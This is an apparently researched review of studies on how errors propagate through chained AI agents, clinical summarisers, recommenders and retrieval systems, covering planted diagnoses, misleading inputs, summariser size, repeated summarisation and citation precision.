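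Some of the lower ratings reflected a real defect. In 87 of the 266 cases in which a gate caught an error, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't insert the correct one. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on the agent to follow a note about it.

The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. They were this precise because they had the correct figures in advance. A working system would have to look up each figure in the filing, and the lookup could fail or return the figure for the wrong year.

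### The Markov model of propagation

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. An error begins as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. Each hand-off k has an escape probability sₖ, the chance that the gate there misses the error. The chance that an error survives the whole chain is the product of the escape probabilities:

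P(survival) = s₁ · s₂ · s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The measured survival rate was 16.2 per cent. Singh and Pawar attributed the difference to gates that failed to recognise a number when its format changed, such as from "$71.2 billion" to "71.2B".

The discrepancy is larger for detection. According to the formula, 10.6 per cent of errors should escape every gate, so the gates together should catch 89.4 per cent. In the experiment they caught 76.9 per cent. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors. The second and third should have caught about 48 of the remaining 85, but they caught five. The escapes were not independent. All three gates ran the same matching program, so a number in a format it couldn't read was likely to get past all of them.

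Another problem is that each escape probability is a share of all 346 errors, although many had already disappeared before the second and third gates. The wrong figure was present in 70.2 per cent of cases when the text reached the second gate and in 24.6 per cent when it reached the third. If a gate flags only numbers that are in the text, the three gates caught about 78, 74 and 43 per cent of the errors that reached them. Singh and Pawar's rates of 75, 52 and 11 per cent fall much more steeply. They advise developers with limited resources to leave out the last gate because it catches only 11 per cent of errors, but this advice looks weaker if the gate caught about 43 per cent of the errors still in the text.

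A similar doubt applies to their claim that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined. That gate flagged 75.4 per cent of the errors, but 70.2 per cent were still in the Analyst's text afterwards, against 92.2 per cent in the unchecked version, so most of the flagged figures remained. The sharp fall came after the second gate had flagged many of the same figures again. Perhaps agents have to be warned more than once, or perhaps the Writer is more likely than the Analyst to drop a flagged figure. A run with only the first gate would help settle this.

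The rates may not apply to newer systems. The agents in the detection experiment used gpt-4o-mini, which, like gemini-2.5-flash, is an older, small model. The Reviewer's failure depends less on the model, because the data processing inequality implies that no reviewer can learn from the text alone which of two plausible cost figures is in the filing.

### Chains in which every agent sees the original question

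Errors can also shrink along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Every agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, and the errors arose naturally. The team split each answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 on how poorly reference facts supported it. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Across all hand-offs, the next agent corrected 35.2 per cent of the claims, left 21.3 per cent as uncorrected hallucinations and amplified 7.3 per cent.

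These agents had an advantage over Singh and Pawar's. A model that has learned about photosynthesis in training can detect a mistake in another model's explanation of it, but its training is unlikely to have covered one company's costs for one year. The financial case is the closer comparison for a pipeline that handles patient records.

The order of the models also exaggerates the improvement. Each model's reported average matches the average for its position in the chain, so in the main runs GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The falling score may therefore partly reflect the change of model. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and between 0.33 and 0.34 when it went last, which suggests that seeing earlier answers helped, but by less than the headline figure.

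Some of the gain came from leaving claims out. About 15 per cent of the claims disappeared or became worse through unnecessary correction, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

### Planted diagnoses in patient records

Liu and colleagues applied the paired design to 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of anonymised hospital records. The database predates language models, so AI tools had written none of the original notes. A reader model received all the notes from an admission, in order, and wrote the Brief Hospital Course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. This second stage produced another summary, not a treatment recommendation.

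The planted error was a *diagnostic overcall*, an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. Liu and colleagues chose a condition that appeared in neither the patient's diagnostic codes nor the text of the chart. The condition was either "related", meaning it often occurs alongside the patient's main diagnosis, or "unrelated", meaning it rarely does. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, added the condition to an existing note in the hedged wording that doctors use, such as "cannot be excluded".

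An AI-written passage might affect the reader whatever it contains, so both records in each pair contained AI-written text. Qwen first rephrased the passage without changing its meaning, and the record with this version served as the control. Qwen then inserted the overcalled diagnosis into the rephrased passage to make the other record.

To calculate the *induced propagation rate*, let mᵢ equal 1 if the hospital course for admission i mentions the condition as possible or confirmed, and 0 if it doesn't. For n admissions,

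π = (1/n) · Σ mᵢ(planted) · [1 − mᵢ(control)]

A pair adds 1 to the sum only if the condition appears in the text written from the planted record and not in the text written from the control. If it appears in both, the second factor is zero, because the reader would have mentioned the condition without the planted error. The formula ignores pairs in which the condition appears only in the control text, so it can slightly overstate the effect when a reader mentions conditions at random. This should be rare here, since the condition wasn't in the original chart.

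For the main reader, Gemma-4-26B, 24.6 per cent of the related diagnoses and 16.1 per cent of the unrelated ones reappeared. The difference was not statistically significant. Among the six readers scored on this task, rates ranged from 5.8 to 31.2 per cent for related conditions and from 2.5 to 23.9 per cent for unrelated ones. A second evaluator model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave nearly the same results for the main reader, at 23.8 and 15.6 per cent.

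The readers almost never made the error worse, and none turned the possible diagnosis into a confirmed one in more than 0.6 per cent of the pairs. Liu and colleagues had told the readers to write only from the notes and to keep any hedges, so a reader that copied "possible heart failure" was following its instructions. This may explain why the two readers with the most accurate summaries of the original records, Gemma-4-26B and Gemma-4-31B, also passed on the most overcalls, while the least accurate reader, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, passed on the fewest. The pattern is loose, though, since Llama-4-Scout ranked third for accuracy but had a related rate of only 6.2 per cent.

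The length of the planted passage also seems to matter. When Nemotron wrote the overcalls instead of Qwen, the main reader's rates fell to 10.2 and 8.3 per cent. Nemotron typically added five or six words, while Qwen added sixteen. Among edits of seven to twelve words, the two writers' overcalls reappeared at almost the same rate, 13.5 and 14.3 per cent. These groups are small, but they suggest that an error's prominence affects its chance of reaching the next stage.

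A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs without knowing which text came from the planted record. The clinician agreed with the evaluator model on 22, which supports the automatic counts. However, the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted errors to be genuine overcalls and considered most of the others reasonable, given the record. Liu and colleagues had searched the charts for each condition's official title and a list of synonyms, so a condition recorded under another name could look absent. About 95 per cent of Qwen's edits also used the official title word for word, which clinicians seldom do.

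Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls reappeared, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. This is not an estimate of the propagation rate, because half of the sample was pairs in which the evaluator had already found propagation. The five cases are the closest the study comes to a recommendation, and they rest on one person's judgement.

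The planted diagnoses had little detectable effect on the usual quality scores. Liu and colleagues compared each text with the hospital course the patient's clinician wrote, using ROUGE-L (which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share), a measure of similarity in meaning, and a language model's ratings of accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Across all the readers and both types of condition, only 2 of 70 comparisons showed a detectable change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. One extra possible diagnosis changes only a few words of a long text, so it has little effect on a score averaged over the whole document.

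### Note bloat

The other half of Liu and colleagues' study concerned *note bloat*, the build-up of redundant text in a record. They inserted AI-written summaries of a patient's earlier notes until these made up between 5 and 50 per cent of the record. To reach a share d in a record that started with W words, they had to add dW/(1 − d) words. A 6,000-word record needs 2,000 more words to reach 25 per cent, or about ten 200-word notes.

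For comparison, they put other text of the same length in the same places: passages copied from the patient's problem lists, random snippets of earlier notes, or standard phrases with no information about the patient. These additions made little difference to the hospital course, but the AI summaries made it worse. When the summaries filled half the record, the evaluator's accuracy rating, out of 5, was 0.47 points lower than with random snippets and 0.43 points lower than with standard phrases. When they filled a quarter, the ROUGE-L score was lower for all seven readers than with copied problem lists, by between 0.66 and 1.13 points.

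A further control separated the wording of the AI notes from their content. Qwen reworded the copied problem lists but kept every finding. ROUGE-L scores with the reworded lists differed from those with the originals by at most 0.07 points. When AI summaries filled half the record, they lowered the score by 0.92 points relative to the reworded lists. The harm therefore came from what the summariser selected and how it arranged the material. A reader did about as badly whether or not it had written the inserted notes itself.

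The effect is small, roughly half the ordinary variation between two attempts at the same text. When AI notes filled half the record, the hospital course contained about five more claims than with copied problem lists. The share of claims that the clinician's version supported fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the share that it contradicted rose by only 0.6 points, so the effect doesn't consist mainly of false statements. A clinician leaves many true details out of a hospital course, so an extra claim may be true but unnecessary. The summaries seem to have led the reader to include more, perhaps by repeating minor details that it would otherwise have left out.

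The original notes stayed in the record in both halves of the study. This matches a hospital where software reads the full chart along with earlier AI notes, but not a pipeline that passes on only the summary.

### Planted errors that change a diagnosis or a treatment

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, directly measured how bad input affects diagnoses and next steps. They tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, making 21 variants, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each variant worked first from the case alone, then from the same case with a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis. The misleading opinion left the correct diagnosis out of its list of possibilities and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. The error came from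 a simulated clinician rather than a summariser, and the models could still see the full case.

With the misleading opinion, the variants included the correct diagnosis in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The change was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting gained 0.2. For GPT-5, reasoning reduced the loss from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

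An expert's opinion that contained the correct diagnosis raised the average score by 20.4 points. Lopez and colleagues can't tell how much of this gain came from better reasoning and how much from copying, because a model could improve its score just by repeating the expert's list. Still, the two results together suggest that a recommender that also has the original case gains more from a good hand-off than it loses from a bad one, at least on difficult cases chosen for publication.

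The averages for diagnosis don't show a more serious problem with the next steps. Clinicians had sorted the misleading steps by how much harm they could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of those that could lead to death, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1 per cent. Many of these recommendations appeared in fewer than half of the 20 runs. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average rate for potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. Running the model repeatedly can help here because the model has the full case to reason from in every run.

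Marking the clinician's opinion as uncertain in the prompt also helped GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. A summariser that turns "possibly" into a plain statement removes this kind of signal.

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when they added a single false sentence to multiple-choice medical questions. Across 11 model configurations and 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 per cent, and 51.5 per cent of the answers that had been correct became wrong. Most of these changed to the wrong option that the false sentence supported, so the models were using the claim and not just making more random errors.

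Accuracy on the original questions was a poor guide to how well a model resisted the false sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting answered 83.5 per cent of the original questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 at its medium setting answered 81.3 per cent. But the false sentence overturned 65.0 per cent of Gemini's correct answers and 36.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's. A developer who chose between them as recommenders by accuracy alone would have picked the one that the false sentence misled more often.

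These results overstate what an ordinary summary error would do. A model wrote each false sentence to support a chosen wrong answer, whereas a summariser's mistakes don't consistently favour any one answer. Some of the sentences may also have made the original answer doubtful. A panel of clinicians and researchers reviewed a sample and judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3 per cent of cases. On the other hand, many of the false sentences misstate general medical rules, such as a threshold for treatment, which a model could check against its training, but it could not check a false statement about one patient's oxygen level that way.

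False statements did less damage when the models also saw a true one. In another version of the test, the models saw a true statement supporting the correct answer and false statements supporting each of the wrong answers. Average accuracy was 70.5 per cent, almost the same as on the clean questions. The true statement corrected some wrong answers, but 18.7 per cent of the originally correct answers became wrong. The stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10 per cent of their correct answers.

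The style and apparent source of a false claim affect how readily models accept it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, false claims attributed to an authority such as a guideline or discharge note overturned 69.5 per cent of correct answers, more than the average for all false sentences. A separate study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 models. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), mistakes in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than mistakes in social media conversations. Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on the study, warns in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a model may repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as though it were standard care. Medical summarisers write in a similar style to those notes, so a recommender may be especially likely to accept their mistakes.

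## Experiments that replace the source with a summary

To measure how much harm an ordinary summary does, with its own mistakes rather than planted ones, researchers give the recommender the same cases twice, once with the full source and once with only the summary. The difference in accuracy is the net effect of summarising. If a recommender gets 90 of 100 charts right from the full text and 87 right from summaries, the net loss is 3 percentage points, but the summaries may have caused eight new errors and corrected five.

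### Enlarging the summariser or the recommender

He and colleagues used this design to find out which of the two models matters more. Their summarisers were small open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numerical settings a model learns in training, and "7B" means seven billion of them.) Their recommenders were GPT-4o, a 72B Qwen model, and Llama models from 1B to 405B.

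The experiment used five datasets. LongHealth has 20 fictional patients, each with 20 questions and a record of 5,000 to 7,000 words. For each question in FinanceBench, which Singh and Pawar also used, the team cut a passage of 21,500 tokens around the answer. QASPER has questions about scientific papers. For these three datasets, the summariser saw the question and had to extract the relevant information without answering it. GPT-4o-mini then marked the recommender's answers. The other two datasets were WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT, and FineWeb, which contains web pages. The summariser condensed the conversations without seeing a question, and the web pages both with and without one. For these two datasets, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer.

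Replacing the smallest Qwen summariser (1.5B, which the paper rounds to 1B) with the 7B version raised accuracy on LongHealth by 60 per cent. Replacing a 70B recommender with a 405B one raised accuracy by at most 12 per cent on LongHealth and at most 1 per cent on FinanceBench. Each change makes the model about five times larger, so He and colleagues advise developers to put computing power into the summariser first.

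The comparison is uneven, because a 1.5B model has much more room to improve than a 70B one. He and colleagues found that accuracy levels off once the recommender has somewhere between 8B and 70B parameters. Their headline figures therefore compare enlarging the summariser while accuracy is still rising steeply with enlarging the recommender after accuracy has levelled off. The figures are good evidence that a strong recommender can't make up for a weak summariser, as the data processing inequality would suggest, but they don't show that the summariser's size always matters more than the recommender's.

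With GPT-4o as the recommender, summarising sometimes improved the answers. On LongHealth, GPT-4o was 4 percentage points more accurate with summaries from the 7B and 8B models than with the whole record. On FinanceBench, summaries from these models led to 97 per cent of the full-source accuracy. On FineWeb, larger summarisers came close to the full-text result. GPT-4o probably did better on LongHealth because the summaries were easier to read, since the summariser was given the question and could produce a short text with little irrelevant material.

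All the main models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. A 7,000-word record is short for a current model, so the summary's gain over the full source is the result least likely to hold today. The benefit of a larger summariser is more likely to hold, because newer Qwen 3 models, which reason before answering, showed the same trend on QASPER.

Larger summarisers also produced shorter summaries. The 7B Qwen model's were up to 4.6 times shorter than the 1.5B model's, and He and colleagues calculate that it therefore needed only 1.3 per cent more computation per summary. That figure appears to count only output tokens, although a summariser's input is far longer than its output. Asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length but hardly affected accuracy.

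The team also tried the arrangement in a simple "Deep Research" system. On 20 research tasks, GPT-4o's reports scored 2.3 per cent higher with summaries from a 14B Qwen model than with the raw search results, at 28 per cent of the cost. The score covers comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well the report follows instructions. It doesn't directly measure factual accuracy, so a report could repeat a summariser's fabrication and still score well.

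### Estimating how much information a summary keeps

To score summaries without running a recommender, He and colleagues use the mutual information between source and summary. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Take N documents and have the summariser write M summaries of each. In the question-answering tests, both numbers were 20.
2. For each summary, calculate the probability that a language model would write exactly that text from the summary's own document. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
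3. Calculate the probability of the same text given each of the N documents in turn, and take the average.
4. Subtract the logarithm of that average from the logarithm of the probability in step 2, then average the result over all the summaries.

In symbols, with zᵢⱼ as the jth summary of document xᵢ, the estimate is

Î(X; Z) = (1/NM) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [log p(zᵢⱼ | xᵢ) − log((1/N) · Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ | xₗ))]

When the summariser sees a question Q, every probability is also conditional on Q.

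For the two women whose charts differ only in the line about penicillin, the estimate is zero if the summariser always drops that line, because each summary is then equally probable from either chart. If the summariser keeps the line, a summary that mentions the allergy has almost no chance of coming from the other woman's chart. The average in step 3 is then half the probability in step 2, so the estimate is log₂ 2, or one bit, which is the information needed to tell the two charts apart.

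The estimate cannot exceed log N, which is about 4.3 bits for 20 documents. In the LongHealth test, those documents described 20 different patients. A summary that gave a patient's name and date of birth would be very unlikely to come from another patient's record, so it could score close to the maximum with or without the allergy. The estimator measures how well a summary identifies its source among the others, which is easier than keeping every fact a decision might need. On FinanceBench, the scores levelled off with summarisers of only 3B parameters. He et al. saw this levelling off mainly in collections of very different documents.

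Small models also tend to give high probabilities to nonsense. The team therefore used a 7B or 8B model from a different family to calculate the probabilities for most estimates. Changing that model moved the whole curve up or down but didn't alter the trend with summariser size.

He and colleagues then borrow two terms from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect compression. They define the rate as bits of mutual information per token of summary, and the distortion as the recommender's error rate:

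R = I(X; Z | Q) / L

D = 1 − accuracy

Here L is the summary's length in tokens. Because the rate R is divided by length, it measures density, not the total amount kept. A summary with 4 bits in 100 tokens has the same rate as one with 2 bits in 50. The curve fitted to the results, D(R) = C · e^(−bR) + D₀, falls as the rate increases, and D₀ is the error that remains however dense the summary becomes.

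Mutual information tracked performance. Among Llama summarisers on FineWeb, its correlation with perplexity was −0.84 on questions whose answers appeared in the text. A developer could use mutual information to choose between summarisers, but a high score wouldn't show that a particular summary was safe to use.

### What the summaries got wrong

He and colleagues also counted three kinds of summariser error. The summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3 per cent of the errors, no answer in 33.3 per cent, and an answer without some necessary details in 30.4 per cent. The last two kinds, both omissions, made up nearly two-thirds of the total. Three examples from LongHealth show how the recommender responded to each kind.

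One question was when a Mr Fisher was first diagnosed with heart disease. The summary gave October 1995, when he had a kidney biopsy, but the record mentions a heart attack in 1989. The recommender repeated the 1995 date with no sign that anything was wrong.

Another question was which heart procedure the patient had in May 1995. The record mentioned it only in a list of other diagnoses, and the summary described a hospital stay in 2020 instead. The recommender gave no answer.

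The last question was where Mrs Done's skin cancer had spread. The summary included a tumour in the front of the brain and a lymph node in the neck, but reduced the rest to "multiple metastases". The recommender's answer listed those two sites and "multiple unspecified locations", so it left out the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone.

Both omissions led to an empty or vague answer, which software could treat as a signal to go back to the record. But this happened only because the question was about the missing fact. A request for an antibiotic isn't about allergies, so omitting the penicillin reaction in the invented chart wouldn't produce such an answer.

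### Predicting heart failure from shorter notes

LongHealth's patients are invented, but *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with 64,734 real admission notes from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database that Liu and colleagues used. The second model had to predict whether each patient had heart failure, and about 22 per cent did.

The team produced three kinds of summary. For the *one-step* version, a model condensed the note in a single pass. For the *structured* version, it wrote separate summaries of the main complaint, medical history, examination, and social and family background. For the *distilled* version, another model condensed the structured summary again. The team then trained three language models to predict heart failure from each kind of text. The table gives their average results.

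| Text | Average length | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 words | 0.94 |
| One-step summary | 262 words | 0.93 |
| Structured summary | 195 words | 0.92 |
| Distilled summary | 87 words | 0.90 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The models misranked about 6 per cent of such pairs with the full notes and about 10 per cent with the distilled summaries. The best of the three models scored 0.92 with distilled summaries.

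The distilled summaries were a little over a fifth as long as the notes. The paper also gives a ratio of 19.8, which is the percentage of text removed (79) divided by the percentage of AUROC lost (4.0). This ratio is easy to mistake for the reduction in length.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result, with AUROC rising from about 0.82 for full notes to about 0.86 for summaries. F1, a score that combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, was about 0.77 for full notes in both versions. The team therefore probably changed how it calculated AUROC, and the later figures are the better ones to use.

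Even the later figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost when a summary replaces the source. Oss Boll and colleagues trained each model on about 46,700 examples of the kind of text it would later read, with the correct answers attached. If the summariser often drops a history of heart failure but keeps the drugs that treat it, a model trained on its summaries can learn to rely on the drugs. A general-purpose recommender hasn't been trained on those summaries, so it would probably lose more accuracy. Heart failure also leaves many signs in a note, so a summary can omit several of them and still contain enough for a prediction, but a penicillin allergy may appear in only one line, which a summary could leave out entirely.

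Ratings of the summaries only partly matched how useful they were for prediction. Phi-4, a Microsoft model used as an evaluator, rated the distilled summaries best at avoiding fabrication, with 3.92 out of 5 against 3.75 for the one-step summaries, but the distilled summaries led to the worst predictions. The relevance ratings matched the prediction results better, since the one-step summaries ranked first on both relevance and AUROC.

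### When summaries improve a prediction

Choudhuri, Polgreen and colleagues found in *Summarizing Clinical Notes using LLMs for ICU Bounceback and Length-of-Stay Prediction* that summaries were more useful than the original notes for predicting which patients would return to intensive care before leaving hospital. They used 2,840 stays from MIMIC-III. Llama 3 summarised each progress note and listed complications that might follow. Another model turned each summary into a set of numbers, and a small network combined these, in order, with tabular data such as age and blood test results.

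With the tabular data alone, AUROC was 0.62. Adding the original notes raised it to 0.66, while adding Llama 3's summaries instead raised it to 0.70. Summaries from one medically trained version of Llama 3 raised it to 0.71, but those from another did no better than the notes. For predicting length of stay, the summaries improved one measure but barely changed F1.

The lists of complications probably explain much of the gain. In one example, Llama 3 read a note and named sepsis, pneumonia and kidney failure as risks. Such a list adds medical knowledge that a small network could hardly learn from 2,840 stays, though it adds no new facts about the patient. Only 12 to 15 per cent of the combined medical terms in the summaries and notes appeared in both.

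The way the team cleaned the text may also have helped the summaries. A program removed every number from them before the second model read them, which would make "lactate 4.1" meaningless but leave "raised lactate" intact. If the original notes were cleaned the same way, they would have lost more, because progress notes are full of measurements.

The evidence is also thin, because only 137 of the stays led to a return to intensive care (the paper's table swaps the two counts). The margins of error that Choudhuri and colleagues give describe the variation between three training runs, not the uncertainty from having so few cases.

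Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models with Temporal Reasoning for Longitudinal Clinical Summarization and Prediction*, found no similar benefit. They had a model extract a list of important events from a patient's data, then gave the same model both the data and the list. With the list added, Mistral 7B's version of the hospital course scored 10.0 on ROUGE-L against the doctor's version, down from 12.3. The models were small and the scores measure only shared wording, so this is weak evidence of harm. Each model wrote its own list, so the list couldn't supply any knowledge the model lacked.

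Whether a summary helps seems to depend on what limits the second model. GPT-4o had to find a few facts in a long record, and a summariser given the question could find them for it. The small network in the intensive-care study needed medical knowledge, which Llama 3 supplied. The heart-failure models were trained for the task and could read a 412-word note in full, so a summary mostly removed information. A capable current model reading a chart of a few thousand words is probably closer to this last case.

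### Summaries of summaries

The distilled summaries, produced by two rounds of condensing, lost more than twice as much AUROC as the structured summaries they came from. The second round may have introduced errors, or the text may have become too short. Oss Boll and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because they didn't condense the notes to 87 words in one step for comparison.

*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) compared summaries of summaries with summaries of the original text, all written by people. The experiment used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. One online worker cut an abstract to about 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64. Each abstract went through eight of these chains. Other workers summarised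 the original abstract directly to each length. Any difference between a chained summary and a direct one of the same length must come from the chain rather than the length limit.

The team broke each abstract into about nine facts, and workers judged whether each summary captured, omitted or contradicted them. Chaining did the most damage to the conclusion, the most important fact, which chained summaries stated correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. Details about the participants survived better. At 64 characters, they made up 29 per cent of the facts that survived intact in chained summaries, compared with 14 per cent in direct ones. Conclusions made up 4 per cent in chained summaries and 13 per cent in direct ones.

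At first, workers seldom left out the conclusion entirely. In the chained summaries of 500 characters, conclusions made up only 2 per cent of the missing facts but 33 per cent of the contradicted ones. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died at a higher rate, but that the association reversed once the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors. This qualification became harder to follow as the text shrank, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the study. A recommender that relied on that summary would give the wrong advice about coffee.

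A key phrase that had survived several rounds became more likely to survive the next one, whereas a fact became less likely to. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases also lost less meaning in later rounds, even compared with summaries that were equally accurate at the start. This suggests that a summariser should copy important terms instead of rephrasing them.

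Workers who started from the best summary of the previous round preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as workers who started from the abstract, probably because the summary was easier to understand. The exceptions were the conclusion and the main treatment. Workers who knew more about the medical topic kept more facts when they had the original abstract, but their knowledge made no detectable difference in the chains, where they no longer had the abstract to check for mistakes.

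Language models can distort a text even when they don't have to shorten it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate passages of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check what share of the claims in each English version had support in the original. That share fell slowly when the other language was French and much faster when it was Thai. In the most complex chain, each round passed through four other languages and randomly switched between two models. The share was about 5 per cent after ten rounds of this chain.

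One news report was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the second round, the value had become "up to £50,000" and the car was damaged rather than wrecked. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. As in the human chains, a conspicuous detail, the number 50,000, remained after the claim it belonged to had been lost.

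Stricter instructions to preserve the text slowed the drift, and so did a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase English texts repeatedly, and accuracy again declined, though more steadily.

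The experiments tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so newer and larger ones may drift more slowly. A low temperature is likely to help less with repeated summarising than with repeated translation. A translation can settle into wording that no longer changes, including any mistakes from the first rounds, but a summariser that has to shorten the text each time must keep choosing what to remove.

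## Retrieval systems that check answers against summaries

A retrieval-augmented system often adds citations to its answer so that a reader can check each statement. If a summariser condenses the documents first, the recommender receives only the summaries. Its citations may then point to the summaries instead of the documents, so a reader who follows one compares the answer with another AI-written text.

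### Where errors enter

A system of this kind retrieves passages and summarises them, and then a recommender generates an answer and cites the texts it used. The search can miss a relevant passage. The summariser and the recommender can each omit, invent or distort information, and the recommender can also cite the wrong text for a true statement.

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sorted errors into 16 types at four stages. Their system split documents into passages (chunking), searched for matching passages (retrieval), ranked them and forwarded the best (reranking), and wrote the answer (generation). It had no summariser. The table shows where the errors occurred in 832 wrong answers to English questions about finance, law and medicine.

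| Stage | Wrong answers | Share | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 28.7% | A cut separates a passage from its context (207) |
| Retrieval | 262 | 31.5% | The search misses a relevant passage (229) |
| Reranking | 59 | 7.1% | A relevant passage ranks too low (53) |
| Generation | 272 | 32.7% | The model misinterprets a passage (178) |

(The paper prints 29.7 per cent for chunking, but its own counts give 28.7.)

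In one chunking error, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", because the name was in an earlier passage, so the search missed it. In a reranking error, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found both defendants' sentences, but the reranker forwarded only one. In a generation error, the model invented a history of Parkinson's disease for a previously healthy patient. Fabrications like this made up only 34 of the 832 errors, while in two-thirds of the wrong answers, the error occurred before the last model started writing.

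These shares are approximate because a program assigned the stages, and it agreed with human annotators on only 57.8 per cent of the 377 wrong answers that both classified. The annotators looked for the earliest stage with an error, because errors propagate, and attributed 93 answers to generation. The program attributed 122 to generation, so it probably undercounts errors that start earlier.

The program works backwards. If the recommender received enough of the relevant passages, the program attributes the error to generation. This rule would fail in a pipeline with a summariser, because the summariser could receive all the right passages and still leave the answer out of its summary. The program would then attribute the error to the recommender, and a developer might replace the wrong model.

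Leung and colleagues also used the classification to improve their system. They cut documents at sentence boundaries and forwarded more passages, which reduced wrong answers from 832 to 534. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and fabrications from 34 to 53. Some of these may have been present before the changes but counted as earlier errors, since the program assigns each wrong answer to only one stage.

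*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the missing stage, compression, on 4,102 cases whose sources averaged about 3,100 tokens. Each case required the summariser to keep one of three things: the evidence for both readings of an ambiguous name, a condition attached to a fact, or a minority view that the source mentioned in a single sentence. A summary passed only if it kept every required fact. Gemma-4-31B passed in 66.8 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 61.6 per cent, even though the prompts included worked examples. No model built for compression reached 10 per cent.

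Checking the final answers would miss some of these failures. Man and colleagues point out that a model can answer correctly despite a faulty summary if it learned the answer in training or can guess it from how the question is posed.

### Emitted and grounded citation precision

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they accompany. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measures it against both the text that the recommender received (*emitted* precision) and the original source (*grounded* precision).

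Suppose a leaflet says that a vaccine protects people for five years and that most adults need two doses. The summariser produces two short summaries, "Protection lasts ten years" and "Most adults need two doses". The recommender repeats both statements and cites the matching summary for each. Both statements agree with the cited summaries, so emitted precision is 2/2. The leaflet supports only the statement about doses, so grounded precision is 1/2. Mody uses the term "attribution laundering" for treating agreement with a summary as evidence of support from the source.

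A text supports a statement if it *entails* the statement, meaning that the statement must be true whenever the text is. A citation earns credit if all the texts cited for a statement together entail it, and the cited text either entails the statement by itself or is needed for the others to do so. Mody used a small language model, DeBERTa-v3, to judge entailment.

To calculate grounded precision, an evaluator must know which part of the source each compressed text came from. A summariser that writes new sentences usually doesn't label their origin, as a program that copies sentences can, so Mody tried to recover the link. For each summary, a program picked the ten source sentences with the most similar wording, and DeBERTa kept any that entailed the summary on its own. If it kept none, citations of that summary earned no credit.

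### Six ways of preparing the source

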